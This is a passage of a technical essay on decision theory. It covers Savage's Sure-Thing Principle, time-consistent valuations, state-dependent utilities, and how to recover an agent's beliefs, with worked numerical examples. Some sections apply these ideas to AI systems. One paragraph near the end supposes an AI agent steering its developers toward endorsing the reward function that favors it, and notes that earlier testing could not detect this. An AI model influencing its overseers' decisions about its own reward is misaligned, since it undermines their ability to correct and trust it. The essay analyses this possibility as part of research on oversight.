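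4. Now replace $h$ with $k$. The price outside $A$ changes to some $z'$, but $x$ and $y$ stay the same. So $f_A k \sim x_A z' \succeq y_A z' \sim g_A k$.

The third step fails for the agent that considers only the worst outcome. When $z$ is low enough, the agent is indifferent between $x_A z$ and $y_A z$ whatever $x$ and $y$ are, so we cannot infer from its preferences which of $x$ and $y$ is larger.

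The prices also define a later preference, since after learning $A$ the agent can prefer whichever act has the higher price on $A$. Under P2 this preference is dynamically consistent, because $f_A h \succ g_A h$ exactly when $f$ has the higher price on $A$. It is also branch-independent, because an act's price on $A$ does not depend on what the act would have yielded outside $A$.

### The form of the valuations

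A second theorem says what consistent valuations look like. It starts from the valuations themselves instead of from preferences. Let $\mathcal{E}_0(f)$ be the amount at which the agent values $f$ today, and let $\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{G}}(f)$ be its value after the agent learns which cell of $\mathcal{G}$ contains the true state. The later value is a single number in each cell. For every act $f$ and every event $A$ in $\mathcal{G}$, the theorem assumes

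$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{G}}(f_A 0) = \mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{G}}(f)_A 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{E}_0(\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{G}}(f)) = \mathcal{E}_0(f)$$

The first condition says that once the agent knows $A$ occurred, replacing an act's outcomes outside $A$ with 0 does not change the act's value. The second, the paper's definition of time consistency, says that the later values, treated as an act, are worth as much today as the original act. Applying the second condition to $f_A 0$ and then the first gives $\mathcal{E}_0(f_A 0) = \mathcal{E}_0(\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{G}}(f)_A 0)$. This is the defining equation of a conditional Chisini mean, so by the earlier theorem the agent must obey P2.

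If $\mathcal{E}_0$ is also strictly monotone and continuous, and if there are at least three disjoint events that are not null, the valuations must have the form

$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{G}}(f) = u_{\mathcal{G}}^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_P[u(f) \mid \mathcal{G}]\big)$$

Here $P$ is a probability measure that gives probability zero to exactly the agent's null events. The utility $u(\omega, x)$ is the utility of amount $x$ in state $\omega$, and it may differ from state to state. The expression $\mathbb{E}_P[u(f) \mid \mathcal{G}]$ is the expected utility of $f$ within the cell that the agent has learned. The function $u_{\mathcal{G}}(x)$ is the expected utility of receiving $x$ for certain within that cell, and its inverse $u_{\mathcal{G}}^{-1}$ converts utility back into an amount. For a cell $A$ with finitely many states, the value $m$ therefore solves

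$$\frac{1}{P(A)}\sum_{\omega \in A} P(\omega)\,u(\omega, m) = \frac{1}{P(A)}\sum_{\omega \in A} P(\omega)\,u(\omega, f(\omega))$$

The conditional value is thus the sure amount with the same expected utility as the act, given what the agent has learned. Conversely, any such utility gives consistent valuations if it is continuous and strictly increasing in the amount and has finite expectation.

The proof uses a representation theorem by the economists Peter Wakker and Horst Zank to derive a state-dependent utility from P2. Berton and colleagues had to add a proof that this utility can be continuous in the amount of money, a question Wakker and Zank had left open. If the utility jumped, an average utility could fall inside the jump and correspond to no amount.

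The three events are necessary because P2 says very little when there are only two states. Suppose the cautious agent faces just two equally likely states. Every event that leaves something open is then a single state, and the agent never violates P2 on a single state. Its conditional values exist too, since learning the state reveals the outcome. But no utilities that add up across the two states can represent its preferences. It is indifferent between (0, 5) and (2, 1), which it values at 1.25, and between (2, 8) and (3, 5), which it values at 3.5. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ were such utilities, then

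$$u_1(0) + u_2(5) = u_1(2) + u_2(1) \quad \text{and} \quad u_1(2) + u_2(8) = u_1(3) + u_2(5)$$

Adding the two equations and canceling the common terms gives $u_1(0) + u_2(8) = u_1(3) + u_2(1)$. The agent would have to be indifferent between (0, 8) and (3, 1), but it values them at 2 and 1.5. So the equivalence between P2 and conditional values holds even with two states, but the utility formula does not follow.

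### An agent whose valuations fit

Suppose four states are equally likely and an amount $x$ has utility $x$ in state 1, $3x$ in state 2, and $2x$ in states 3 and 4. The agent will learn whether the true state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. The act $f$ yields the amounts 8, 0, 6 and 2 in states 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of amount $x$ | $x$ | $3x$ | $2x$ | $2x$ |
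| Outcome of $f$ | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Utility of $f$ | 8 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Conditional value of $f$ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Utility of the conditional value | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

On {1, 2}, the utilities of $f$ average 4. A sure amount $x$ has an average utility of $(x + 3x)/2 = 2x$ there, so the conditional value of $f$ is 2. On {3, 4}, the utilities of $f$ average 8 and a sure $x$ again has an average utility of $2x$, so the conditional value is 4.

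The equation for all four states also holds. The utilities of $f$ and of (2, 2, 4, 4) each add up to 24, so both acts have an expected utility of 6. A sure $x$ also has an average utility of $2x$ over all four states, so the certainty equivalent is 3 both before and after the replacement.

The conditional value on {1, 2} is 2, half the average payment of 4, because $f$ pays the 8 in the state where money adds least to the agent's utility. If $f$ instead paid 0 in state 1 and 8 in state 2, the utilities would average 12 and the conditional value would be 6. The probabilities of getting 8 and 0 are the same in both cases, so they alone do not determine the value.

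The replacement works because expected utility is a sum over states, so a change on {1, 2} affects only the terms for states 1 and 2. *Rating criteria, risk measures, and risk consistency* (2025) uses this fact to show that expected utility satisfies P2 even when utility depends on the state. It writes the value of each spliced act as one integral over the event and another over the rest, and the second integral cancels when two acts agree outside the event. This requires the values to be finite. If the shared part had an infinite expected loss, both acts would too, and a difference on the event could no longer affect the ranking. The theorem of Berton, Doldi and Maggis avoids this problem because it covers only bounded acts and assumes that every fixed amount has a finite expected utility.

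### The cautious agent's valuations do not fit

Now suppose the cautious agent holds (9, 0, 10) and will learn whether the state is in {1, 2}. Replacing the 10 in state 3 with 0 gives (9, 0, 0), which the agent values at 1.5. It values $(x, x, 0)$ at $x/3$ for any positive $x$, so its price on {1, 2} is 4.5. Its price on {3} is 10. The only candidate for a conditional value is therefore (4.5, 4.5, 10).

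| Event $A$ | $f$ on $A$, 0 elsewhere | Value | Candidate on $A$, 0 elsewhere | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | (9, 0, 0) | 1.50 | (4.5, 4.5, 0) | 1.50 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 10) | 1.67 | (0, 0, 10) | 1.67 |
| All states | (9, 0, 10) | 3.17 | (4.5, 4.5, 10) | 5.42 |

The first two equations hold, but the third fails by 2.25, because the replacement raises the worst outcome from 0 to 4.5 without changing the average, and the agent gives the worst outcome a weight of one half. When the agent priced (9, 0) on its own, state 3 already paid 0, so removing the 0 from state 2 did not raise the worst outcome. Today the agent would give up to 2.25 in every state to exchange its act for the promised prices, although it considers each price exactly fair in its own case.

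The agent could instead apply its usual rule to the states that remain. After learning {1, 2}, it would value (9, 0) at half of 4.5 plus half of 0, which is 2.25. This does not help either, because today it values (2.25, 2.25, 10) at 3.54, which is still more than the 3.17 it assigns to (9, 0, 10). Also, 2.25 is not its price for (9, 0) on {1, 2}, since it values (2.25, 2.25, 0) at 0.75 and (9, 0, 0) at 1.5.

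### What the theorem assumes about learning

One number for {1, 2} would satisfy the last equation. The cautious agent values (1.8, 1.8, 10) at 3.17, the same as the original act. So after learning {1, 2}, the agent could value (9, 0) at 1.8 if state 3 would have paid 10, and at 4.5 if state 3 would have paid 0. Today's valuation would then match the later ones in both cases. But this agent gives up branch-independence, because its value for what remains depends on a payment it now knows it will not receive.

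The definition of a conditional value excludes this solution by always putting 0 outside $A$, and the second theorem excludes it by assuming $\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{G}}(f_A 0) = \mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{G}}(f)_A 0$. The argument from prices to P2 likewise requires the price on $A$ to stay the same when $k$ replaces $h$. The theorem therefore shows that an agent must satisfy P2 if its valuations are to be both consistent and independent of branches that did not occur. An agent that violates P2 can still keep today's value consistent with its later ones if it lets the later values depend on those branches.

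The theorem also requires conditional values at every event. If the cautious agent were certain to learn the exact state in one step, each cell would contain a single state and the conditional value of any act would be the act itself, so every equation would hold trivially. The agent's valuations are inconsistent only for information that leaves some uncertainty within a cell.

Outcomes must be numbers, and more must be better in every state (monotonicity), because the proof finds each price by raising an amount until the agent is indifferent. P2 makes sense for outcomes of any kind, such as a wet walk or a swim with friends, but there may be no sure outcome exactly as good as a given act, so the act may have no price. Monotonicity can fail even when outcomes are numbers. A farmer wants more water in a drought and less in a flood, so an act whose outcomes are amounts of water violates it.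 Describing the outcomes as the farmer's income instead might satisfy it.

All the conditional values come from a single preference, the one the agent has today. Doldi and Maggis prove that under their conditions the conditional value is unique except on null events. Today's preference therefore determines how the agent must value acts later to stay consistent with it. If the agent learns $A$ and then gives an act a value other than its conditional value, the new value is inconsistent with the old preference, even if it is reasonable in itself. The theorem gives no reason to favor the old preference when the two conflict, as they may after retraining.

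Other models do not derive everything from one initial preference. Maggis and Maran (2020), in *Stochastic Dynamic Utilities and Intertemporal Preferences*, build up preferences step by step along a fixed flow of information. They mention a fund manager who starts taking more risks under the stress of heavy losses in a market crash. In their model, a separate relation compares payoffs that arrive at one date with payoffs that arrive at a later date. Under their axioms, the agent prefers a payoff $g$ at time $s$ to a payoff $f$ at a later time $t$ exactly when

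$$u(s, g) \ge \mathbb{E}_P[u(t, f) \mid \mathcal{F}_s]$$

where $\mathcal{F}_s$ is the information available at time $s$. Utility here can change with the date and with what has happened so far. The fund manager's new attitude to risk then belongs to the utility function for the states in which the market crashes. This model can accommodate a change of values, but only one that the agent's preferences already tie to what it might observe.

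### Preferences that depend only on probabilities

An earlier theorem reaches a similar formula by another route. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, start with known probabilities and assume that the agent's valuation is *law invariant*. This means that two acts have the same value today if they give the same probabilities of the same outcomes, whichever states those outcomes occur in. An independent random number arrives at each date, and the agent's later valuations must be consistent with today's along this one sequence. Under conditions of monotonicity and continuity, the valuations must have the form

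$$c_t(f) = u^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[u(f) \mid \mathcal{F}_t]\big)$$

where $c_t(f)$ is the value of $f$ at time $t$. The utility $u$ no longer depends on the state. The agent with four states above, whose conditional value changed from 2 to 6 when the 8 and the 0 changed places, is consistent but not law invariant, so this theorem does not cover it.

The result becomes even more restrictive if adding a sure amount to an act always raises its value by that amount. Then, writing the agent's valuation as an amount of money, the only possibility is

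$$c_t(f) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\gamma f} \mid \mathcal{F}_t\big]$$

together with its limiting cases. Finance researchers call the negative of this amount the *entropic risk measure*. A single number $\gamma$, the agent's aversion to risk, determines everything. When $\gamma$ approaches 0, the value approaches the expected outcome, and when $\gamma$ goes to infinity, it approaches the worst outcome. The worst case appears in this theorem because it replaces strict monotonicity with a weaker condition, that a possible loss must always count as bad. As the example above showed, valuing only the worst outcome violates P2, so consistency along a sequence of observations does not guarantee P2 once strict monotonicity is gone.

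The proof shows how the agent's attitude to very small bets determines its valuation of every act. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent wins or loses a small amount, and the agent receives just enough compensation to be indifferent to taking the bet. For a bet of 1 and $\gamma = 1$, the compensation is about 0.43. The compensated bet has value zero, and by time consistency so does a series of such bets, even if the agent decides when to stop based on the results so far. If the bets are small enough, a suitable stopping rule can give the final total nearly any desired probability distribution. Because the valuation is law invariant, an act with the same distribution must have the same value as the series. The compensation for small bets therefore determines $\gamma$, which determines the value of every other act.

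If the cautious agent applies its rule to acts with known probabilities, it meets all these conditions except time consistency. It considers only the distribution of outcomes, and adding a sure amount to an act raises the act's value by exactly that amount. Its rule is not entropic, so it cannot be time consistent. Kupper and Schachermayer cite similar failures for two widely used measures of financial risk, value at risk and average value at risk.

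Berton and colleagues also note that part of the connection with P2 was already visible in the actuary Hans Gerber's work on insurance premiums. Gerber studied premium rules that are consistent under all possible information. If such a rule is consistent for the information "did $A$ occur?", then its ranking of two risks that differ only on $A$ cannot depend on the values they share outside $A$. This is close to the step from prices to P2. Berton and colleagues drop law invariance and prove both directions of the equivalence, but they require consistency at every event instead of along one sequence of observations.

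Law invariance is a strong assumption when information arrives over time. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that the entropic result already holds with two periods. They point out that the result depends on ignoring when the agent learns the outcome. If two bets each pay 1 with the same probability, law invariance requires the agent to value them equally today, even if one is settled tomorrow and the other the day after.

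They propose a weaker condition, which requires two acts to have the same value only if they match in both their probabilities and the way information about them arrives. When the schedule of information is fixed, this condition allows many more consistent valuations. The agent works backward one period at a time, applying to each period a rule that depends only on probabilities. The cautious rule is allowed, and the agent may use a different rule in each period.

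Suppose a cautious agent values the act (9, 0, 10) by working backward. If it will first learn whether the state is in {1, 2}, it values (9, 0) at 2.25 and then (2.25, 2.25, 10) at 3.54. The agent calculates today's value from its later ones, so they cannot conflict. If it will instead first learn whether the state is 1, it values (0, 10) at 2.5 and then (9, 2.5, 2.5) at 3.58. If it will learn the exact state in one step, it values the act at 3.17. The act and its probabilities are the same in all three cases, so an agent that stays consistent in this way must know the order in which it will learn things before it can value an act.

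## Utilities that depend on the state of the world

The agent with four states put a different utility on money in each state, and its conditional values were still consistent with each other. Savage's full set of postulates leads to a simpler representation, with the same utility function in every state and one probability for each event. An agent can update consistently without such a representation, but then no one can tell from its choices which part of its behavior comes from beliefs and which from values. This matters to anyone who wants to change only one of them.

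### A sum over states

For finitely many states, the basic result is a theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, restate it for choice under uncertainty and extend it to infinitely many states. Suppose that at least three states are not null and that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and strictly monotonic. Then the preferences satisfy P2 exactly when we can write the value of an act as a sum with one term for each state:

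$$V(f) = V_1(f(s_1)) + V_2(f(s_2)) + \dots + V_n(f(s_n))$$

Each function $V_j$ gives the value of receiving an amount of money $x$ in state $s_j$. The functions for two non-null states can differ in any way, as long as both increase with $x$. For the agent with four states, the functions are $x/4$, $3x/4$, $x/2$ and $x/2$.

The agent's preferences determine these functions almost completely. We can add a constant to each function and multiply them all by the same positive number, but multiplying only one would change how the agent trades money in one state against money in another.

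Wakker and Zank show that, with infinitely many states, P2 and strict monotonicity allow an act that pays at least 1 in every state to rank below a sure 0. They exclude such cases with a stronger continuity condition. They then find the value of a complicated act by bounding it above and below with acts that take only finitely many values, much as one defines an integral.

The sum makes updating easy. When the agent learns that $A$ occurred, it drops the terms for all states outside $A$. The terms that remain are the ones that decided between $f_A h$ and $g_A h$ when the agent made its plans, so the later preference matches the earlier one. Some evidence makes certain states more likely without ruling any out. If $\lambda_j$ is the likelihood of the evidence in state $s_j$, the updated value of an act is

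$$\lambda_1 V_1(f(s_1)) + \dots + \lambda_n V_n(f(s_n))$$

No prior probabilities appear in this formula. Wakker and Zank conclude that Bayesian updating depends more on P2 than on prior probabilities. They contrast their theory with one by Mark Machina and David Schmeidler, who kept probabilities and dropped P2. In that theory, updated preferences depend on what would have happened outside the event the agent learned, so the agent gives up branch-independence.

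### What P3 and P4 add

Wakker and Zank do not drop P3, the postulate that no news reverses the ranking of outcomes. Their outcomes are amounts of money, and more money is better in every state. They drop Savage's next postulate, P4, under which the size of a prize cannot affect which event an agent would rather bet on. For outcomes with $x \succ y$ and $x' \succ y'$ and any events $E$ and $F$:

$$x_E y \succeq x_F y \iff x'_E y' \succeq x'_F y'$$

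In *An additively separable representation in the Savage framework*, Hill (2010) derives a representation of this additive kind without assuming P3 or P4.

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015), the philosopher Jean Baccelli uses variations on a well-known example to show what each postulate excludes. Mr. Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her, and someone wants to infer from his bets how likely he thinks the operation is to succeed. If she lives, $x$ dollars have utility $x$ for him.

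In one variation, he would become more cautious after her death, and $x$ dollars would then have utility $\sqrt{x}$. He considers survival and death equally likely. For a prize of 100 dollars, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10 percent chance and can happen only if she lives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × 10 = 5). For a prize of 9 dollars, he would rather bet on her death, by 1.5 to 0.9. His preference between the two bets depends on the size of the prize, which violates P4. In another variation, he would renounce worldly goods if she died, so that $x$ dollars would have utility $-x$. This violates P3 but satisfies P4.

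Neither violation makes Mr. Smith inconsistent over time. Dynamic consistency requires his preferences for a given state to stay the same over time, while P3 requires them to be the same in different states. If he would renounce worldly goods on his wife's death, for example, he can plan to keep his winnings if she lives and give them away if she dies, and he will want to follow the plan in either case.

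Without P3, however, an act may have no price. Suppose he considers survival and death equally likely. Any sure amount $x$ then has an expected utility of $x/2 - x/2 = 0$, while an act that pays 100 dollars if she lives and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 50, so no sure amount is as good as that act. Berton and colleagues assume strict monotonicity, so their theorem does not cover him, even though he satisfies P2.

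### Probability times utility

In another variation, Mr. Smith would carry on after his wife's death but enjoy everything half as much, so $x$ dollars would then have utility $x/2$. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates. He thinks she is equally likely to survive or die, but each dollar counts for twice as much in his bets if she lives. Savage's method assumes that money has the same utility in both cases, so it puts his probability that she survives at two-thirds, and no bet on the operation could reveal the error.

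The same thing happens with any state-dependent utility. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, writes $\mu(s)$ for the probability of state $s$ and $u_s$ for the utility function in that state. Choose any other probabilities $\tilde\mu(s)$ that are positive in every state, and set

$$\tilde u_s = \frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\, u_s$$

The product of probability and utility in each state stays the same, and so does every preference between acts. The agent with four states therefore has at least two equally good descriptions.

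| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description: probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| First description: utility of $x$ | $x$ | $3x$ | $2x$ | $2x$ |
| Second description: probability | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Second description: utility of $x$ | $2x$ | $2x$ | $2x$ | $2x$ |
| Product under both | $x/4$ | $3x/4$ | $x/2$ | $x/2$ |

Watching the agent learn does not help distinguish the two descriptions. Under the first description, the act that pays 8 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 has a conditional value of 2 given {1, 2}. Under the second, the probabilities given {1, 2} are 1/4 and 3/4, so the value is again 8/4 = 2. Now suppose that the agent also receives evidence that is twice as likely in state 1 as in state 2. The probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3 under the first description and 2/5 and 3/5 under the second, and the act's value rises to 3.2 under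 both.

In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006), the statistician Robert Nau calls the assumption of state-independent utilities "ultimately arbitrary and untestable", because a larger scale of utility in one state affects preferences in exactly the same way as a stronger belief in that state. Nau also considers agents that cannot compare every pair of acts. A set of state-dependent utilities represents such an agent's preferences, and the usual state-independence axiom guarantees only that at least one member of the set can be separated into probabilities and a utility function that is the same in every state.

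Some decision theorists see no problem here, since all the descriptions predict the same choices. Tsakas replies that people often want to know someone's beliefs for other reasons. In his example, a woman thinks that her paralyzed husband has a 10 percent chance of recovering. She would pay at most 10,000 dollars for insurance that pays 100,000 if he stays paralyzed. Anyone who assumed that an extra dollar is worth the same to her in both cases would infer that she thinks his chance of recovery is 90 percent, but it is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. An employer who made that inference, and who would extend the husband's contract only if his chance exceeded 80 percent, would extend it by mistake.

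### Changing beliefs or values alone

The two descriptions also stop being interchangeable once someone edits the agent. Suppose a developer works with the second description, decides that the four states are equally likely, and resets each probability to 1/4, leaving the utility at $2x$ in every state. Given {1, 2}, the act that pays 8 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 is now worth 4 instead of 2. Before the edit, the agent preferred a sure 3 to this act. Now it prefers the act, although it has learned nothing. The agent satisfies P2 both before and after the edit, so testing P2 at either time would reveal no violation.

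Under the first description, the same instruction would have had no effect, because the probabilities are already 1/4. An instruction to make money matter equally in every state changes nothing under the second description, but under the first it can produce the same reversal by replacing $x$ and $3x$ with $2x$. The effect of an edit therefore depends on the choice of description, which the agent's behavior cannot settle.

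The edit multiplies the four products in the table by 2, 2/3, 1 and 1. By the updating formula, evidence with likelihoods in those proportions would have had the same effect, so the agent now acts as if it had seen something three times as likely in state 1 as in state 2. A developer who has such evidence can safely multiply the agent's current probabilities by the likelihoods, because the result is the same under every description. Setting the probabilities to fixed values is safe only if the developer also adjusts the utilities to compensate.

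The developer may want the reversal. If the agent really believed that state 2 was three times as likely as state 1, and was wrong, its old preferences were mistaken. But the developer would first have to know that the figure of 3/8 was the agent's actual belief, rather than a belief of 1/4 combined with a greater need for money in state 2.

### Ways to recover the beliefs

Savage admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Later proposals all add information that choices between ordinary acts do not provide.

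The simplest addition is a pair of outcomes whose utilities are the same in every state. If $a$ has utility 1 and $b$ has utility 0 whatever happens, then

$$P(A) = \frac{V(a_A b) - V(b)}{V(a) - V(b)}$$

Wakker and Zank discuss this idea, which comes from the economist Edi Karni, and note that the knowledge about $a$ and $b$ has to come from outside the agent's preferences. The developers of a learned system may know what score their reward function gives to each outcome, but they can't infer from that score what value the trained system puts on the outcome.

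Another approach uses very large payments. If the utilities of the states themselves are bounded, they distort the agent's bets less and less as the stakes grow. Tsakas objects that, with people, such payments are either extremely expensive or hypothetical. Simulated payments to an AI system cost nothing, but the system would have to treat them as real.

Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed asking people about hypothetical situations. In a version that Baccelli discusses, Mr. Smith compares lotteries over combinations such as "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded". Every probability is stated, so his answers depend only on his utilities and not on his own beliefs about the operation. The values behind his actual bets combine his probabilities with his utilities, so dividing by the utilities gives his probabilities. *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*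 (Wakker, 1987) adapted the method, which originally required outcomes to be lotteries over prizes.

Baccelli favors this approach but stresses its drawback. Mr. Smith cannot choose between a situation in which the operation probably succeeds and one in which it probably fails, because he has only the beliefs he has. No choice of his could therefore express the preferences he reports in his answers. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in this way.

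It is easy to ask a language model such questions, but harder to know whether its answers reflect the values that guide its actions. The method includes a check, since the hypothetical preferences must agree with the actual ones within each state. But only the answers determine the missing comparison between utility in one state and utility in another.

Jacques Drèze's approach relies on agents that can influence which state occurs. An archer who is offered 100 dollars for missing a target can miss on purpose, and observers can learn about both an agent's beliefs and its utilities from how it uses such influence. Developers could build test environments that give an AI system this kind of influence. The approach does not work for facts the agent cannot affect, such as the result of Mrs. Smith's operation.

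Jay Lu instead studies how an agent's choices vary with the information it has. Tsakas considers this method promising but notes that it needs many observations. That is less of an obstacle with software, which developers can restart from the same point and test thousands of times.

Tsakas's own method adds a second uncertain fact, a *proxy*, that is related to the first but does not matter to the agent once the first is settled. Suppose that the paralyzed husband enters a drug trial, with a 50 percent chance of getting a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he got, so her bets on the placebo in each case reveal her actual beliefs about it. Suppose these are 12.5 percent if he recovers and 75 percent if he does not. If $p$ is her overall probability that he recovers in the trial, then

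$$0.5 = 0.125\,p + 0.75\,(1 - p)$$

so $p = 0.4$. The probability that he both recovers and got the placebo is 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05. Dividing by 0.5 gives a 10 percent chance of recovery on the placebo, which is also her belief about his chance without the trial.

This needs only two answers, and similar proxies are easy to invent. For example, one could tell the agent about a forecast that came from either an expert or a random source, with known odds. To use the method on an AI system, developers would need the system to accept the announced odds and to have utilities that don't depend on the proxy itself. They cannot confirm the second condition from the system's choices between acts.

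In some AI systems, developers may also be able to read probabilities directly from a component that learns only to predict observations, because its training does not depend on how the system values outcomes. These probabilities are the system's beliefs in the relevant sense only if the component that chooses actions uses them unaltered.

### A utility that switches on a fact

An agent may be unsure which of two reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, is correct. We can treat the answer as a fact about the world and include it in the description of the state. The agent's utility is then $R_1$ in states where $R_1$ is correct and $R_2$ in the rest. Suppose the agent must choose between a fast and a careful way of doing a task, and thinks the two functions are equally likely to be correct.

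| Method | Score if $R_1$ is correct | Score if $R_2$ is correct | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Careful | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The agent prefers the careful method but will prefer the fast one if it learns that $R_1$ is correct. This is not a preference reversal, because the agent's best plan was always "fast if $R_1$ is correct, careful if $R_2$ is", which has an expected score of 3.5, and its later preferences fit that plan. The agent violates P3 because the two functions rank the methods in opposite orders, but it satisfies P2.

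The units of a reward function are often arbitrary. Dividing every score in $R_2$ by 3 does not change which method $R_2$ favors. But if the agent still considers the two functions equally likely, the careful method's expected score falls to 1.5 while the fast method's stays at 2, so the agent switches to the fast method. To preserve the agent's preferences, the developers would also have to raise the probability it assigns to $R_2$ to 3/4. Testing the agent only in cases where it knows which function is correct would not detect the switch, because its choices in those cases stay the same.

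In the extreme case where $R_2$ gives every outcome the same score, the event that $R_2$ is correct is null, and the agent acts as if it were certain of $R_1$, however likely it considers $R_2$. Similarly, in another of Baccelli's variations, nothing would matter to Mr. Smith after his wife's death, so he bets as if he were sure that she will live. In a theorem from *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, the agent's probabilities are likewise unique only within the set of states where it does not find all prizes equally desirable. Because the event that $R_2$ is correct is null, the agent's earlier plan does not constrain what it should prefer if it learns that $R_2$ is correct.

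Adding 100 to every score in $R_2$ does not change the agent's choice of method, because both methods gain equally. This relies on Savage's assumption that acts do not affect which state is true. Suppose instead that the relevant fact is which function the developers will endorse, and that the agent can influence their decision. The extra 100 then gives it a reason to steer them toward $R_2$. No one could have detected this from its earlier choices between methods, because those choices would have been the same whatever constant was added to the scores in each state.

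## How a violation becomes a preference reversal

The theorem about conditional values starts from only the preferences the agent has when it plans. The agent also has preferences after it learns something, which come from whatever rule it then applies. If the agent violates P2, these later preferences will usually either conflict with its plans or depend on payments it knows it will not receive.

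### From the two conditions to P2

Suppose an agent is dynamically consistent and branch-independent, and that its preferences are complete and transitive before and after it learns $A$. Suppose also that $f_A h \succ g_A h$ when it plans. Let $k$ be any other act.

1. By dynamic consistency, $f_A h \succ_A g_A h$.
2. By branch-independence, replacing $h$ with $k$ makes no difference after the agent has learned $A$, so $f_A k \succ_A g_A k$.
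3. If the agent had planned the opposite with $k$ in the background, so that $g_A k \succ f_A k$, dynamic consistency would give $g_A k \succ_A f_A k$. This contradicts step 2, so $f_A k \succeq g_A k$.

A change of background therefore cannot reverse a strict preference. P2 also rules out a strict preference turning into indifference. If $f_A k \sim g_A k$, continuity lets us raise $g$'s outcomes on $A$ by an amount so small that the agent still prefers $f$ when the background is $h$. By strict monotonicity, it now strictly prefers the improved $g$ when the background is $k$, which is a reversal that step 3 has already excluded.

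The extra conditions are needed because an agent can violate P2 and still be dynamically consistent and branch-independent. An agent that values each act only by its worst outcome does so if it applies the same rule to whichever states remain possible.

Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, finds an argument of this kind in Savage's book and points out that nearly every version of it also relies on *reduction*, the premise that the agent judges a plan only by the outcome it yields in each state. An agent that cared about when it made its decisions, apart from their outcomes, would violate reduction.

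### Decision trees and families of preferences

The best-known argument of this type is about behavior in decision trees, which are diagrams that branch wherever the agent makes a choice or learns how some uncertainty turned out. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considers rules that specify what an agent does in every such tree and imposes two requirements on them:

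- *Consistency in subtrees*: at any point in a tree, the agent does what it would do if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- *Consequentialism*: the consequences the agent ends up choosing depend only on which consequences are available, and not on how the tree arranges them. This is broader than the economists' condition of the same name.

A decision tree shows how these lead to the Sure-Thing Principle. The agent first learns whether $A$ occurred. If it did, the agent chooses between $f$ and $g$, and if it did not, the agent gets $h$. Consistency in subtrees means that the choice between $f$ and $g$ cannot depend on $h$. Consequentialism means that the result must be the same as in a single choice made in advance between $f_A h$ and $g_A h$, so that choice cannot depend on $h$ either.

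Hammond also derives things that the short argument above assumed. The agent's behavior must reveal a complete and transitive preference that satisfies the independence axiom and a form of the Sure-Thing Principle. If continuity is also assumed, the agent must maximize expected utility. Most of the debate is about the requirement of consistency in subtrees, which anyone who thinks that what might have happened can matter will reject.

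In a later version based on avoiding regrettable consequences, Hammond derives expected utility with no zero probabilities. Null events show why, since an agent that is planning does not care what it will do if one occurs. If its later preferences had to match its plan exactly, including this indifference, it still could not care after the event had occurred.

Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, starts from preferences instead of behavior, with a separate preference for each event the agent might learn. Dynamic consistency and branch-independence take the place of P2 in Savage's theory. Together with further conditions, they imply that the agent maximizes expected utility and updates its probabilities by Bayes's rule. Economists had relied on such connections for years, but Ghirardato notes that nobody had explicitly proved them without assuming some probabilities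 from the start.

*Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* (Epstein and Le Breton, 1993) assumes dynamic consistency instead of the Sure-Thing Principle (P2). As Wang (2003) summarizes the result in *Conditional preferences and updating*, an agent that is dynamically consistent and satisfies the rest of Savage's axioms must update by Bayes's rule. That rule operates on probabilities, so the result excludes anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices, which fit no single assignment of probabilities.

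The result restricts beliefs but not attitudes to risk, so it does not rule out the cautious agent. That agent gives each of its three states a probability of one third. When it learns that the state is 1 or 2, it updates by Bayes's rule and gives each of those a probability of one half. Its preferences reverse because of how it combines these probabilities with outcomes.

### The cautious agent changes its mind

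Let $A$ again consist of states 1 and 2. Act $f$ pays 9 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, $g$ pays 4 in both, and both acts pay 0 in state 3. When it plans, the cautious agent values $f$ on $A$ at 1.5 and $g$ on $A$ at 1.33, so it plans to take $f$ if $A$ occurs. Then it learns $A$ and applies its rule to the two remaining states. The average payoff of $f$ is now 4.5 and its worst is 0, so the agent values it at 2.25. Since $g$ pays 4 for certain, the agent now prefers $g$.

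While state 3 was possible, the worst outcome was 0 whatever the agent did on $A$, so the safety of $g$ gave it no advantage. Once the agent has ruled out state 3, choosing $g$ raises the worst outcome from 0 to 4. The conflict arises whenever the payoff in state 3 is less than one third. If the payoff is higher, the agent plans to take $g$ and still wants $g$ after learning $A$.

A trader can profit from this reversal by charging 0.1 for each swap. Suppose the agent starts with $g$ on $A$, the act (4, 4, 0).

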